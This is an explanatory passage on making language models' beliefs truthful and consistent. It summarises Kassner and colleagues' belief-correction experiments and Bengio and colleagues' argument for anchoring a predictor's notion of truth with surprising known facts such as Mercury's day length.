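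Two experiments support this. In the daffodil example, the known fact made the loss favor the right correction, and the version of Llama trained this way on implications became very accurate on new facts. Kassner and colleagues also had a person correct their system's wrong beliefs, about six on average, after the first tenth of the questions. Final accuracy and consistency each rose by 2 percentage points beyond the direct effect of the corrections. They describe this test as preliminary.

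Bengio and colleagues make a broader version of the argument. A claim in their system has to fit measurements, proofs, paraphrases, translations and statements by many independent sources. A predictor that used "true" to mean "widely believed" would need extra complexity to fit all this evidence, so training should favor the ordinary meaning. They don't prove this, and they say developers would need to test it.

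Anchors help only where the truth differs from alternatives such as popular belief. "Paris is the capital of France" doesn't help separate the two, because it is both true and widely believed. A more useful anchor is a surprising truth, such as "A day on Mercury is longer than its year." Developers therefore need known facts that contradict common opinion, and these are hardest to find on subjects where experts share the public's mistakes. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to remain uncertain or decline to answer where the evidence doesn't settle what a claim means or whether it is true.
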